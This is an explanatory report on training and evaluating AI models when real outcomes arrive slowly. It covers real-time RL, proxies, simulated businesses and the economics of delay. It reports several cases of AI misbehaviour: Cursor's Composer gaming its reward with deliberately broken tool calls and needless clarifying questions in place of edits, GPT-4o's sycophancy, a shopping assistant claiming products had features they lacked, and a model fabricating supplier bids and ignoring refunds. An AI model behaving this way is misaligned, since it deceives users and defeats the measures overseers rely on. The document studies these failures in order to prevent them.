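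In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments. A simulator can reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the work, so Cursor also wanted to learn from real users.

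Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model. It converts the users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and runs tests to catch any serious decline. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. According to Jackson and colleagues, the reward is so noisy that training needs large batches even with on-policy data. Off-policy data would make training even harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, well within one cycle. If Cursor had to wait 30 days for the response, the model that suggested the edit would be 144 versions old by then.

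The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time for a response | −10.3% |

The first two are better signals than acceptance because users have seen more of the result, but neither shows whether the software works a year later. The gains are also small, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error.

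#### Two reward hacks

Cursor's Composer model found two ways to get better rewards without doing better work, one of which was to write broken tool calls. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so they had no effect on training. Composer then learned to write a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1, and that the model has a 20 per cent chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call receives 0. Each penalty for a failed attempt also makes valid calls less likely on similar tasks, so broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by training on broken calls as negative examples.

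In the second hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

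Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when it doesn't do its job. Both hacks support this argument, but they also changed something Cursor could measure quickly. If Composer learned to write working code that would be hard to maintain a year later, neither an hour of user feedback nor a five-hour test cycle would reveal the problem.

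Cursor expects its feedback to become slower as models take on longer tasks in the background, because users may check on them only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect fewer but clearer rewards, because a user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor describes a later model, Composer 2.5, as better at sustained work on long tasks, and credits the improvement to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

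### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more detailed account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

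Before release, users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, and automatic evaluations found no major problem. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

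The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same signal as the reward. If training raises the share of thumbs-up ratings by making the model more agreeable, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings will show an improvement. The expert testers used different criteria and noticed a problem that didn't show up in the ratings.

This episode only partly resembles the flattery example. OpenAI published no figures on whether users became less likely to return, and it withdrew the model too soon to find out. Its explanation was an early assessment that did not separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. The episode shows that a widely used early signal can favour flattery, but it gives no measure of the long-term harm.

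OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The last two changes add quick checks that don't require waiting for late outcomes.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Users can give better feedback if they first find out what the model's advice led to. *RLHS* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, tests a way to apply this idea without waiting for the real outcome. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what happens after a conversation and collects a rating only after the simulation.

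The main experiment used a shopping assistant. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

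A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples. In one condition, it judged them right after the purchase decision. In the other, it first received information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The table shows the results for a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO. The ratings run from −1 to 1.

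| Training feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own base model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, almost all customers were satisfied, but the average utility was so low that at least 71 per cent must have bought an unsuitable product. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, it was more likely to admit that no product met the requirement, and customers were better off even though they gave lower ratings.

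The method works because the assistant can't improve a simulated outcome by praising a product. The simulator doesn't use the conversation to determine whether the television has 8K resolution, so even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to mislead the customer. This may explain why the much smaller simulator worked nearly as well.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another assistant, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

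| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate measures how often people regretted their decision, not regret as defined in bandit theory. Participants rated the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference, much as OpenAI's test missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o.

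The shopping task is an easy case for hindsight. The important fact was whether a product had a feature, which was already settled at the time of purchase, so the simulator only had to reveal it. Participants were also assigned their requirements and didn't live with the products for months. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. For a business plan or a medical treatment, the simulator would have to predict the outcome correctly.

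### Checking proxies against late outcomes

The best argument for proxies is that a developer only has to trust them until the outcome arrives. It can train on the early signal now, record what the index predicts, and later compare the prediction with the outcome. If the index is wrong, the developer corrects it before training the next model.

In the flattery example, the developer could keep a random 1,000 users on the old model and give another 1,000 the new one. The index predicts that the new model's return rate will be 4 points higher than the old model's, but it is 4 points lower. The sampling error in this difference is about 2.2 points, so an 8-point miss is very unlikely to be chance. The developer can find the cause by comparing only the pleased users, of whom 60 per cent return to the old model and 50 per cent to the new one. Athey and colleagues used the same kind of test for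 surrogacy in the job-training data. The developer can then look for another signal that separates flattery from good advice, such as whether the user later asks the model to correct a mistake.

A proxy can be more precise than the outcome it replaces, because the index leaves out later events that have nothing to do with the model. For example, a customer may cancel after losing a job or moving house. In the job-training study, the researchers calculated that predicting the long-term effect on employment from the first six quarters gave a standard error 35 per cent smaller than using the long-term outcome itself. The added precision helps only if the assumptions hold, since otherwise the estimate may be wrong.

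Athey and colleagues suggest a public library of surrogate indices, listing the smallest set of early signals that matched the long-term results of past studies. A developer could keep a similar record for its own products. If thumbs-up ratings had failed to predict whether users returned to three earlier models, the developer would have good reason not to reward those ratings when training the fourth.

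But an audit can't finish until the outcome is known. If a company releases a new version every five hours and its outcome takes 90 days, it will have released 432 versions before the first audit is complete. A proxy can be accurate at the start and fail halfway through, once the model learns to exploit it. The company can reduce this risk with intermediate checks, such as testing whether first-day ratings still predict who is active after 30 days. It can also stop rewarding increases in the signal beyond the range that earlier audits covered.

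The audit also needs a suitable outcome to check the ratings against. A user's return next month is itself a proxy for being better off, and some people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. A developer that audited its ratings only against returns would conclude that flattery helps users.

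## Simulating the slow outcome

If people understand a slow process well enough to write it down as rules, a developer can compute the late outcome instead of waiting for it. A simulator is a program that keeps track of a situation, such as a shop's stock, cash and customers, and updates it one day at a time:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation on day t, aₜ is what the model does that day, wₜ is what happens by chance, such as a late truck, and f is the set of rules. Applying f ninety times takes very little computing, so a simulated quarter takes about as long as the model takes to make its decisions. An agent that calls its language model 25 times per simulated day, at five seconds a call, finishes a 90-day quarter in about three hours. At Anthropic's pace of one release every 31 days, the ratio of outcome delay to release interval falls from 2.9 to 0.004. The developer can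 also run hundreds of quarters at once.

A simulator can score actions that nobody has tried, which old records can't. But it helps with slow outcomes only if f contains the slow effects. In the earlier example of a company that welcomes new customers by phone or email, f would need a rule for how a call on the first day changes the chance that the customer is still subscribed on day 90. That rule has to come from past results, experts or guesswork. The simulator should also hide from the model what a real manager couldn't see, such as how satisfied each customer is, because otherwise the model learns to rely on information it won't have.

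### A simulated wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a preprint from the company Oro AI, introduces SMB Bench, a simulator that tests whether models act on slow effects. The agent buys produce for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation with only its own notebook as memory. It can search the business records, compare suppliers' prices, place orders and update the notebook.

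The agent also decides what happens when there isn't enough stock for a regular customer. If it has switched on protection for that customer, the simulator buys the missing produce locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Otherwise the customer gets a short delivery and compensation worth 5 per cent of the missing goods' value. Protection costs more on the day, but customers may react to short deliveries by ordering less in the following weeks. If deliveries are 10 per cent short for three weeks, a customer that reacts cuts its orders by two-thirds. It is also easy to miss that sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought from an empty shelf, and that emergency purchases use up cash the agent needs for later orders.

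Each of the six businesses has three versions that look identical to the agent on the first day. Short deliveries affect later orders in the customer-loss version but not in the normal one. In the supplier-shock version, customers react as they do in the customer-loss version, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Comparing the versions shows whether a model responded to a slow effect or would have changed its behaviour anyway.

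The benchmark scores each quarter once, after the last day, by the change in the value of the business. An agent could cheat by neglecting customers in the final weeks, because the resulting losses would fall after the quarter ends. The score therefore subtracts an estimate of the orders the business will lose over the next 28 days, as a proxy for what happens after the quarter.

### Results of leading models

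Bansal and colleagues tested 16 leading models in 859 simulated quarters, which would take a real wholesaler about 212 years. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that orders enough stock to cover expected sales during delivery, plus a 1.5-day buffer. The table shows average profit per quarter for the three models that beat the rule and three that didn't. "Changed" covers the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions.

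| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$10,145 | +$6,551 | +$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$9,346 | +$6,881 | +$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 | +$7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$10,051 | +$4,592 | +$6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 | +$907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +$7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

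Astra and Carbon gained their lead in the changed quarters, while Fable 5.2's advantage over the rule came almost entirely from normal ones. Opus 5.5 came close to the rule when nothing unusual happened but lost money when slow effects were present. All 16 models made less than the $10,795 earned by a scripted expert, a program based on wholesalers' usual practices. The expert protects every customer from the first day, so it doesn't have to learn that short deliveries drive customers away.

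#### Finding the cause without acting on it

The researchers read nine models' notes and reasoning from all 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 quarters (21.4 per cent), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. It also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 quarters (3.7 per cent). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time. On day 33 of one quarter, Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand, and it did not switch on protection until day 71.

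These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Some had little left to correct because they had protected most customers early. In the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer by day 14, and Astra had protected 93.5 per cent of the products its customers ordered. Models may also identify causes without writing them down, and companies often release only a summary of a model's reasoning. In 91 cases, OpenAI's models had recorded in their notebooks why they were holding back orders, but none of the summaries included the reason. Still, in the 69 quarters when a model did write down the cause, full protection followed within three days only 17 per cent of the time.

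The models had the same trouble with ordinary stock. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 per cent of the forecast amount. Unlike a real business, the simulator can restart from any morning with the same random events, so the researchers could test what the missing orders would have been worth. They took 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it should restock. The models had done so in only eight. Placing the orders in a replay raised the value of the quarter by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales.

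One Gemini 4 Argon run shows how a model can learn about a slow effect within a quarter. On day 2, the model protected two customers and left four unprotected. By day 10, the four unprotected customers had cut their orders by almost half, while the other two ordered as much as before. The model protected the four that morning. But when the researchers tracked nine models from day 14 to day 88, none reliably increased protection more in the customer-loss version than in the normal one.

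### Training on simulated quarters

Bansal and colleagues then used the simulator to train open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained on data from four of the six businesses, used the fifth to choose between methods, and kept the sixth for a final test.

#### A reward for each morning's order

They first rewarded a single decision, how many onions to order each morning. The reward compared the order with what the fixed buying rule would have done and allowed for sales missed when the shelf was empty. Training raised this daily score on the training business, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains in the score did not carry over to other businesses.

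The daily score left out some of the ways onion orders affect profit. Suppliers charge extra for small loads, so the best onion order depends on what else is on the truck. Onions left over today take up space tomorrow, and the money spent on them isn't available for tomatoes. The score favoured large orders of one item, and in early versions the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter because it had no room. The surrogacy assumption from the previous section failed here, since much of the effect on profit bypassed the score. The failure was easy to discover because the simulator let the researchers check the 90-day profit straight away. The preprint doesn't give the size of the loss.

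#### Copying successful runs

The researchers next tried imitation, training a 35-billion-parameter model to reproduce 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs by leading models. It became much better at predicting the calls. They then had it take over on day 60 in 24 archived quarters and compared its final profit with that of the model that had originally played each quarter. It won none of the 24, but it had won only one before this training, so the target was hard to begin with.

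In 17 of the 24 quarters, the run ended early because the model made errors that had little to do with buying produce, such as badly formatted tool calls. The archived runs contained the leading models' actions but not their private reasoning, and they used many more calls per day than Qwen models normally make. Even if only one call in 800 causes a fatal error, 71 per cent of runs fail within 1,000 calls. In the seven quarters it completed, the trained model earned $1,284 more than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,763, so the experiment can't show whether it had learned anything about the business. The imitation experiment by Sheng and colleagues worked much better, but they had the complete text of the older model's answers.

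#### Restarting from archived mornings

The third method uses the old runs only as starting points. The simulator replays an archived quarter up to a morning between day 60 and day 85. The model in training, now Qwen3.8-27B, then takes over and plays the rest of the quarter four times, with the same history and the same random events. Each attempt earns a reward R of 1 if its final profit beats that of the archived run, and 0 if it doesn't or if the model breaks off with an error. The advantage of an attempt is

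A = (R − R̄) / R̄

where R̄ is the average reward of the four. If one attempt wins, it gets an advantage of +3 and the other three get −1 each. If all four win or all four lose, there is nothing to learn from that morning and all advantages are zero.

This avoids much of the trouble with old data. The model in training makes every decision after the restart, so the data are close to on-policy, and clipped importance weights only have to correct for small changes between updates. Restarting also shortens the chain of decisions behind each result, because an attempt covers 5 to 30 mornings instead of 90. However, the model practises in situations that stronger models created, and it may not reach similar ones on its own.

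Rewarding the profit in dollars worked less well. An attempt that broke off counted as a loss of $65,000. Suppose one attempt in a group of four breaks off and the other three each lose $20,000. Each of those three is $15,000 better than the average of the other attempts in the group, so training reinforces it even if the archived run did far better. In the first four updates from the same starting points, the share of attempts that the model completed fell from 100 to 69 per cent with dollar rewards, compared with 94 per cent with the 0-or-1 reward.

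The training run had only four updates of 16 attempts each and cost about $606. The table compares the model before and after training on the sixth business, with the same instructions and 12 quarters each time.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
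| Empty shelves recognised as hiding demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

After training, the model identified the problem of hidden demand about as often as before, but it stuck to its decisions to protect customers. Late in its worst quarter, the untrained model compared the $3,305 cost of emergency onions with the $295 penalty for delivering short, and concluded that protection was a waste of money. It switched protection off 31 times in two days, and the short deliveries that followed reduced the value of future orders by $4,177.

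The gain in profit, $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, is much less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The bad quarter just described accounts for 60 per cent of the difference, because the trained model lost only $3,182 under the same conditions. On the fifth business, the two versions performed so similarly that the researchers' selection rule picked the untrained one.

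Written instructions made a larger difference than training. On the fifth business, profit rose by $11,018 per quarter from the first version of the system to the last, partly because fewer runs broke off. Only $1,203 came from the four training updates. About $7,600 came with a newer base-model prompt that added formulas for demand hidden by empty shelves, general advice on wholesale buying, and limits that kept runs from breaking off. Another $2,200 or so came with two rules the researchers had derived from the training businesses' records, which were to protect every customer from the first day and to hold no more of a product than will sell before its price is marked down. The gains from the two rules and from the updates are both smaller than their standard errors, so it is unclear which helped more.

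Keeping customers protected also exposed a new weakness in the trained model's stock management. The model held less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took 1.3 days, so it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for Astra. About 90 per cent of that spending went on goods it could have ordered earlier from a wholesaler on credit.

### Vending machines and start-ups

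Other simulated businesses cover longer periods. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business after about 18 simulated days. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds unreliable suppliers and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. TechFeed reports that this average came from five runs without competitors. The balance is about 18 per cent of the $63,000 that Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, thinks a good human strategy could reach.

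*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates 500 days at a software start-up that begins with $1 million. Research takes weeks to improve the product, poor service damages the company's reputation later, and competitors respond when the product improves. In their best of three runs each, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million, but Sol went bankrupt in its other two. A simple rule without a language model made $15.8 million. That comparison favours the rule, because the researchers tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each model had to learn the business during its run. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a network of vending machines, likewise found that four of five models did worse than a rule for managing stock.

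The designers' choices strongly affect such scores. In CEO-Bench, competitors raise customers' expectations by a random 20 to 50 per cent of any improvement the agent makes to its product. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors, the task became much easier for the model they tested. They also criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because an agent can win better terms with promises that no real supplier would believe.

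### From simulated to real results

A simulator can't teach a model more about slow effects than its designers put in. SMB Bench takes hourly demand, prices and shelf lives from public data, but its designers chose the rule for how customers react to short deliveries. The right strategy depends heavily on that rule. When the researchers added the instructions to protect every customer and to hold less stock, average profit on the fifth business rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones. Each average comes from only two to four quarters, but if they are accurate, the instructions raise expected profit only when the chance that customers react is above about 47 per cent. A developer who wrongly assumed that customers react would train the model to waste money, and the simulated results would appear to support the strategy.

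The effects in SMB Bench are also unrepresentative of what happens to businesses. The researchers screened 42 candidate tasks and kept effects that cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25 per cent of usual revenue in at least four of the six businesses. This selection makes SMB Bench a good test, but a model trained on it may come to expect more hidden dangers than a typical quarter contains. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a general conflict between realism and ease of evaluation, since simplifying a market also removes much of what makes business hard.

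If language models play the customers, nobody has to write a rule for every reaction, but the models' errors enter the simulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, who gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) notes that simulated people also value future rewards less than real people do. When the outcome is slow, simulated customers might therefore be too easily won over by a discount today and care too little about poor service next month.

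A simulator also goes out of date. A developer can update prices and daily demand every week, but to update a rule about what customers do over 90 days, it needs data from customers observed for 90 days. In the earlier example, where the advantage of calls over emails drifts by 2 points a week, a simulator fitted to the latest 90-day results would start with the same typical error as those results, 7.2 points. The error would then grow until the developer refitted the simulator.

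Checking a simulator takes as long as the outcome it replaces. Suppose a wholesaler wanted to confirm in real shops that training produces the $1,489 gain. If real quarters varied as much as simulated ones, the wholesaler would have to run each version of the model in about 28 shops for 90 days for the gain to be twice its standard error. With one shop for each version, the test would take about seven years.

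The main argument for simulators is that one field trial could support thousands of simulated quarters, so the wholesaler wouldn't have to repeat it for every training run. But the trial tests the simulator only for the strategies the shops used, while further training favours strategies that earn more under the simulator's rules, including any that profit from its mistakes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 ignored refunds and fabricated supplier bids. Such behaviour is profitable in a simulator that has no rule for the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow months later.

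So far, evidence that training in simulation transfers to the real world comes from short tasks. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) trained agents to use websites and phone apps simulated by a language model. The agents did better than the untrained model in the actual test environments, where a task takes minutes. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained an agent in a simulated business and then measured its results over months in a real one.

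Some companies have let models run real shops. Anthropic described a small shop in its own office as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. Futurism reports that AI agents running a vending kiosk at a newspaper started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, later did well on Vending-Bench 2, but it hadn't run the kiosk, so its score doesn't show whether success in the simulator carries over to a real shop.

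## How competition changes the value of slow outcomes

A company that tests a model in real shops for 90 days can learn things that no simulator contains. The model's developer may still decide against such a test. Waiting takes little computing or staff time, but rivals keep releasing models, and customers may switch to one of those models before the results come in.

### How fast a lesson loses its value

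Suppose a developer learns how to improve its current model, and the improvement brings in extra revenue from everyone who uses that model. Use of the model halves every m days, and the lesson is useless for any other model. A developer that knows the lesson on release day collects all the extra revenue. A developer that has to wait D days for the outcome collects only the revenue after day D, which as a share of the total is

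V = 2^(−D/m)

The Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Seventeen models took the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. If a model earns extra revenue only while it leads, and is equally likely to lose the lead on any day, the chance that it still leads halves every 49 days. A result that takes 90 days is then worth 28 per cent of an immediate one, and a result that takes a year is worth 0.6 per cent. An investor who discounts future income at 10 per cent a year would value the one-year result at 91 per cent.

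These low values depend on the assumption that the lesson dies with the model. If a share c of its value carries over to later models and doesn't fade, the formula becomes

V = c + (1 − c) · 2^(−D/m)

| Share that carries over | 2 weeks | 90 days | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 28% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| A quarter | 87% | 46% | 25% | 25% |
| Half | 91% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
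| Nine-tenths | 98% | 93% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the carry-over from nothing to half makes a one-year outcome almost 90 times as valuable, while doubling the half-life to 98 days only raises its value from 0.6 to 8 per cent. Lessons that carry over can also go out of date, but usually more slowly than a model loses its lead. If half the value carries over with a half-life of two years, a 90-day result is worth 60 per cent and a one-year result 36 per cent.

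Resolved forecasting questions remain almost fully useful for training later models, while the results of a model's own choices remain only partly useful. Competition should therefore discourage developers from collecting slow results of a particular model's actions more than it discourages them from building archives of past events.

In practice, a developer compares waiting for the outcome with training on a proxy that is available today. Suppose the proxy brings half the benefit of the true outcome. Without carry-over, the proxy is worth 50 per cent of the full benefit and a 90-day outcome is worth 28 per cent. If half the value carries over, the 90-day outcome is worth 64 per cent, and a one-year outcome is worth about as much as the proxy. The developer can also train on the proxy now and correct it later, but then the late outcome adds only the missing half of the benefit. After 90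 days, that half is worth 14 per cent without carry-over and 32 per cent with it. The better the proxy, the less a developer gains by also training on the outcome.

### How briefly models stay current

Long leads are even rarer than the formula implies. With a half-life of 49 days, nearly five of the 17 models should have led for more than 90 days. Only two did, OpenAI's o1 with 98 days and o1-mini with 96, although GPT-5.5 Pro was still leading when Epoch AI collected its data. Before these 17 models, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. But Epoch AI counts even a slightly higher score as a change of leader, and some of the changes fall within the margin of error. Counting only clear improvements would lengthen several of the leads.

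A model can also keep its customers after it loses the lead, so usage data are a better guide to revenue. Vercel, the company behind the six-week half-life mentioned earlier, runs AI Gateway, a service that connects software to many developers' models. According to TechRadar, use of a typical model on the service peaks within four weeks of its release. Clubic reports that three in four teams using a model at its peak move to another within a month. In Vercel's November 2026 report, more than half of requests to language models went to models less than two months old. Two months earlier, TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reported that most tokens went to models less than four months old.

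Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that the company's high-volume customers spread their work over more than 30 models on average. These customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. A hospital that has spent months approving one model for use with patients would probably switch much less often.

The investor Tunguz (2026) measured how many customers stay with a model. After five months, the share remaining ranged from under 10 per cent to about 40 per cent, compared with roughly 90 per cent for ordinary business software. If customers leave at a steady rate, 40 per cent after five months means a half-life of about 115 days. The table shows what each half-life implies if nothing carries over.

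| Measure | Half-life | Value of a 90-day result | Value of a one-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use on Vercel's service | 42 days | 23% | 0.2% |
| Lead on Epoch AI's index | 49 days | 28% | 0.6% |
| Tunguz's most loyal customers | 115 days | 58% | 11% |

The value of a quarterly result depends a good deal on the measure used. A one-year result has a low value on all three measures, so a developer would need some carry-over to justify the wait.

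Many customers don't need the best model. Tunguz also found that about 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, another service that offers many models, came from models that were not state of the art. A developer can therefore earn money from a model that isn't in the lead, so the time a model spends in the lead is a poor measure of how long it stays commercially useful. The figure doesn't show that former leaders keep their customers, because many of these models are cheap ones that may never have led.

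Developers also withdraw old models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*. Epoch AI's data lists its release date as exactly a year earlier. If a customer had used the model on its release day for a decision whose outcome took a year to resolve, the result would have come in on the day the model was retired.

### Strong incentives on measured work

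Competition can also change what a developer's staff spend their time on. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages instead of rewarding results. Part of their answer is that employers can measure only some of the tasks in most jobs, and paying for those tasks draws effort away from the others.

The simplest case has two tasks. A worker spends t₁ hours on measured work and t₂ hours on unmeasured work, and the employer pays a bonus a for each hour's worth of measured results. The worker chooses the hours that maximise

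w + a · t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where w is the fixed wage and C is the personal cost of working, which depends only on the total hours. An hour of either task costs the worker the same, but only measured work earns a bonus. With any bonus above zero, the worker therefore spends no time on unmeasured work. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and may as well follow the employer's wishes, provided that the worker is willing to put in some hours for the fixed wage alone.

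Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, and the value of the product is t₁ × t₂, where t₁ is the hours spent on measured work and t₂ the hours spent on unmeasured work. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400, but a bonus for measured work shifts all the hours to it and gives 40 × 0 = 0. If the two tasks compete only partly for the engineer's energy, the shift is less extreme, but a stronger bonus still reduces unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist.

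An AI company learns its benchmark scores and next month's sales almost immediately, but it has to wait to see how its customers are doing a year from now. The same engineers and computers could work on improving either the fast results or the slow ones. If a higher place on a leaderboard brings in customers and investors, managers have a reason to move people to improving benchmark scores, even if they believe the slower results matter more.

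A company can limit this effect by giving the tasks to different people. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) found that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from neglecting tasks that pay badly. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), likewise stressed that firms use tools other than money extensively. An AI company could set up a team that only tracks late outcomes, although the team would still compete with others for computing time. It could also pay staff partly in shares that they can't sell for several years, but this works only if the share price eventually reflects the slow results.

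The theory doesn't show how strongly any AI company rewards quick results. A slow outcome also differs from unmeasurable work, because the company can measure it if it waits.

### Evidence from cancer research

Medicine offers better evidence that companies avoid slow outcomes, because researchers can see both how long results take and how much companies invest. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) studies cancer drugs. Companies usually have to show that these drugs extend patients' lives before they can sell them. The longer patients live without a drug, the longer it takes to find out whether the drug helps. For example, a private company funded a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

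The researchers matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for each type and stage of cancer.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to other organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Cancer that has returned | Very poor | More than 17,000 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

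Adjusting roughly for the life-years lost to each kind of cancer hardly changed this pattern. But the counts alone don't prove that delay caused it, because early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas for drugs.

To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept an early signal. Trials for leukaemia and lymphoma can routinely use blood cell counts instead of survival (American Economic Association, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?*, 2015), so a trial in patients who live longer doesn't have to take longer. Among cancers with an early signal, research did not fall as survival time rose. Between 1973 and 2003, survival also improved for both the more and the less deadly forms of leukaemia and lymphoma, while the gains for other cancers were mostly among the deadliest.

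A preference for quick results can be reasonable, since patients also benefit when a treatment arrives sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private with public funding. Both fell as trials became longer, but private funding fell significantly more. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on early endpoints or publicly funded trials. The researchers estimated that US cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays.

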